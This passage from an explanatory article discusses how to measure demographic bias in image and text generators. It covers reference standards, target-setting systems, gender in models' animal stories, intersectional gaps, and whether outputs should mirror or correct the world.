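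Taking the worst of four groups in the Qwen audit caused the same problem on a smaller scale. If a model matches its reference exactly and each trait has a true share of one half, the largest gap in 100 pictures will average about 4 points with one trait and 11 with 20 unrelated ones. Jung and colleagues recommend simpler functions for a case with 27 attributes, which make more than 7 billion combinations, because nobody could generate enough pictures.

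The last term of the bound is too small when the two samples differ greatly in size. As printed, it depends on the total, *k* + *m*, so a million reference photographs would make it nearly zero even if the evaluator had generated only one picture. The standard derivation gives *B*√((1/*k* + 1/*m*) ln(2/*δ*)/2) instead, which stays large until both samples are large.

A second bound covers the average over many prompts. It includes the term exp(−*ε*²*N*/8), where *N* is the number of prompts and *ε* is the allowed error. Reducing this term to 5% for an error of 0.1 would require about 2,400 prompts drawn independently from the population of interest, no matter how many pictures each one produced. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real errors are usually much smaller. But the paper compares methods for reducing bias on only seven occupations, so the guarantee doesn't support extending those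 results to other occupations.

### One prompt, two references

Jung and colleagues also show how much the reference matters. They prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 for a computer programmer for the ENIAC, an early American computer whose programmers were six women, then repeated the test with Fair Diffusion, a method that balances gender.

| MPR for gender | Against an even split | Against Google Images |
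|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| With Fair Diffusion | 0.03 | 0.32 |

The balanced pictures almost perfectly match an even split, and they are historically wrong.

The paper describes its Google reference, the top 100 search results, as a women-only standard, but its published values don't fit that description. Both rows rise by 0.29 when the reference changes. This implies that about 65% of the reference pictures showed women if the values double the gap in shares, as the formula for trees does, or about 79% if they don't. A model that drew only women would therefore have scored at least 0.2 instead of zero. Search results may include visitors, engineers and mislabelled faces, so an evaluator who knows the correct answer should use that as the reference.

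### Making the target an explicit input

Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, leave the choice of standard to the user. Their system works in four steps.

1. The user chooses an even split, statistics for a country or the world, or shares of their own.
2. If the target needs statistics, GPT-4o supplies groups and proportions, with sources and a confidence score. If its confidence is low, the system falls back on equal shares of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, a scale from dermatology.
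3. The system writes a separate prompt for each group and divides the pictures among them in the target proportions.
4. A program measures skin tone in the results, and the evaluator compares the observed shares *p*ᵢ with the target shares *q*ᵢ by adding up the squared gaps, Σ(*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)².

In the opening example, the error is 0.08 against an even split and 0.013 against the workforce. Because the gaps in shares are squared, the first error is six times the second, although the first gap is only two and a half times as large.

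The study covered 30 occupations, with 50 ordinary pictures and 50 targeted ones for each occupation and target. In the main model's ordinary pictures of high-status jobs, 69% of people had the second-lightest skin type and under 2% had either of the two darkest. With an even target, the first share fell to 27% and the second rose to 30%.

| Average error from equal shares of light, medium and dark skin | Ordinary prompts | Even target |
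|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision 5.1 | 0.129 | 0.030 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0.147 | 0.013 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| DALL·E 2 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

These are older models. For occupations, the even target applied to racial or ethnic groups, but the table measures evenness of skin tone, and Nizam and Davis acknowledge that the two don't correspond exactly. Prompts such as "a person suspected of a crime" provide a cleaner test because the system set their target directly in skin types. For these prompts, each type came within 2 percentage points of its 16.7% target.

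Dividing the pictures by quota also worked much better than some methods that adjust the prompt without setting a quota. For the same occupations, one such method, EntiGen, gave 77% to 93% of people dark skin, depending on the status of the job. Its average error was 0.378, compared with 0.129 for no intervention. The researchers attribute this to captions, which mention dark skin more often than light skin and so lead the model to respond strongly to descriptions of dark skin and hardly at all to descriptions of light skin.

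The study doesn't check whether mentioning race or skin tone also changes the clothes or the setting. A set of images of doctors could have an even mix of skin tones and still place the dark-skinned doctors in poorer clinics. The system can also exclude groups as easily as it can balance them. The researchers gave nearly all the weight to a single group as a stress test, and they warn that users could do the same with the intent to exclude.

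### Animal stories and two human standards

Stories about talking animals are a good case for comparing standards because no population statistics exist for the characters' gender. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six language models continue a story in which an animal says "I must go to the" river, farm, kitchen or store, and then arrives there. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit. Each model wrote 50 stories of up to three sentences for every combination of animal, setting and temperature, for a total of 23,800 stories. A program then identified which pronouns referred to the animal.

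The spread can be compared with two sets of human data. In a survey, 1,327 people completed nearly the same story. The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025) recorded the gender of more than 800 animal characters in about 300 popular children's books.

| Source | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
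| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Average of the models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| People completing the story | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |
| Children's books | 2.6% | 66.1% | 31.3% | 32% |

The models wrote too few female characters by any of these standards, or by an even split. Only 8 of 3,400 stories about bears had a female bear, and more than half of all female characters were cats.

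The models wrote too few male characters compared with the books, but about the right number compared with the people in the survey. They also wrote more neutral characters and fewer female ones than those people did. The books are a poor standard for neutrality, though, because an author has far more occasions to use a pronoun in a whole book than in three sentences. The last column of the table avoids this problem by leaving out neutral characters.

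The survey also has weaknesses. Its participants were readers of The Pudding, a data journalism site, and they saw only the river version. Finkley and colleagues report that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female character, but the models' figure is an average across all four settings. In the river setting alone, the models' characters were 65.6% neutral, 31.6% male and 2.8% female, which makes the models just under five times less likely than people to write a female character. In this fairer comparison, the models also wrote fewer male characters than people did.

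The researchers argue that neutrality contributes to the erasure of female characters. In the university's article, UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), senior author Melanie Walsh hypothesizes that companies use neutral language to avoid gender bias. The study didn't test this hypothesis, and its results by model give only mixed support to the idea that neutrality itself is the problem. Mistral, the second most neutral model, wrote almost no female characters. But OLMo was the most neutral, and among the characters it gendered, the female share came close to that of the people in the survey.

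### When every single trait matches

A model can meet a standard on every trait and still depict a group badly. Suppose half the people in 100 pictures are women and half live in cities, exactly as in the reference.

| | City | Countryside |
|---|---|---|
| Women, generated | 0 | 50 |
| Men, generated | 50 | 0 |
| Women, reference | 25 | 25 |
| Men, reference | 25 | 25 |

The model's outputs match the reference exactly on gender and on setting when each is checked separately, but the model never shows a woman in a city. The total variation distance over the four combinations of gender and setting is 0.5. MPR is 0 if each of its functions depends on only one trait and 1 if they can combine two.

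Real models have this problem. Dehdashtian and colleagues found that 78% of doctors in hand-labelled Stable Diffusion 3 images were men, rising to 98% for Indian doctors and 100% for Iranian doctors. A repair can also reduce the gap for one trait much more than for several traits combined. Jung and colleagues found that, across seven occupations, Fair Diffusion removed 77% of the measured gap for gender but only 30% of the gap for gender, age and race together.

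Checking every combination of traits soon becomes impossible. Ten yes-or-no traits have 1,024 combinations, so 1,000 pictures would average less than one per combination. The same traits form only 45 pairs, and each pair has four combinations, so 1,000 pictures average 250 per combination. Checking pairs is a sensible compromise, though it can miss a pattern that appears only when three traits are considered together.

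Survey researchers face the same problem when they use language models to simulate respondents. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of making a small model, Phi-3, answer like members of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. They either gave the model a persona in the prompt or used OpinionGPT, versions of the model trained on Reddit posts by members of each group. The models answered each of 193 World Values Survey questions 500 times.

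OpinionGPT came closer to the human answers on single questions for eight of the ten groups. The researchers then checked whether answers to different questions were related as they are among people. For every pair of questions with ordered answers, they computed the correlation across the ten groups' average answers and compared the models' correlations with the human ones.

| Match with the human pattern (1 is perfect) | Between questions | Between topics |
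|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Persona in the prompt | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| One random half of the humans against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The persona did slightly better here, but both methods did very badly. A model can get the share of each answer roughly right on family and on religion without linking the two topics as people do. Which method did better depends on the measure, since OpinionGPT had a smaller typical error in the correlations between questions (0.64 against 0.68).

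Each correlation also rests on only ten points, one per group, and the reported margins of error don't account for how it might change with different groups. The model answered every question separately, so no simulated person answered more than one, and the study can't show whether individuals hold believable combinations of views. Combinations are easier to check in pictures and stories because each one shows a whole person, so an evaluator can count combinations of traits directly.

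### Mirror the world, correct it or follow the user?

The case for mirroring the world is strongest when people will take the output as information. A history textbook that showed equal numbers of male and female surgeons in 1950 would mislead pupils and conceal the discrimination that kept women out.

The case for correcting the world is strongest when a picture makes no factual claim, as with "a doctor" on a clinic's leaflet. Finkley and colleagues argue that visibility in fiction matters to the people shown and to everyone else, who might otherwise never be asked to imagine them. Generated pictures could plausibly change people's views, since older experiments cited in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* found that seeing highly attractive people can lower later ratings of others, but it is harder to say by how much. Supporters of correction also have to say how far it should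 go. If 38% of a workforce are women, they might choose an even split, or 45% to stay slightly ahead of reality, and no principle determines which figure is right.

Using the spread the user asks for as the standard avoids much of this argument, but most prompts don't specify one, so the developer still has to choose a default. The people depicted may want something different from both the user and the developer. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* uses a community's own preferences as the standard, but the community could prefer pictures that are more flattering than accurate.

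Evaluators can resolve much of the disagreement by sorting prompts by how much they leave open. "A doctor" leaves gender open, and reasonable people will choose different standards. An evaluator can report, for example, that the share of men is 20 points above an even split and 8 points above their share of the workforce, and let readers apply their own standard. For "A doctor in London in 1955", historical statistics are the natural reference. For "An athlete at the 2022 FIFA World Cup", an example from Jung and colleagues, every picture should show a man because only men played. A model that drew women in half of those pictures would get a perfect score for gender diversity even though half its pictures were wrong.

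Google's Gemini made this kind of mistake in 2024 when it generated racially varied Nazi soldiers. Baum and Villasenor (2024) observed in *Rendering misrepresentation* that attempts to reduce bias had failed, sometimes producing no diversity and sometimes adding it where it didn't belong. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's system card for its video generator Sora warns that "overcorrections can be equally harmful". Counting outputs can't show whether the harms are equal.

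Even a specific historical scene allows some variation. The ENIAC programmers were a team of six women, so twenty pictures of them should all show women, but if all twenty show the same woman, the model has still misrepresented the team.
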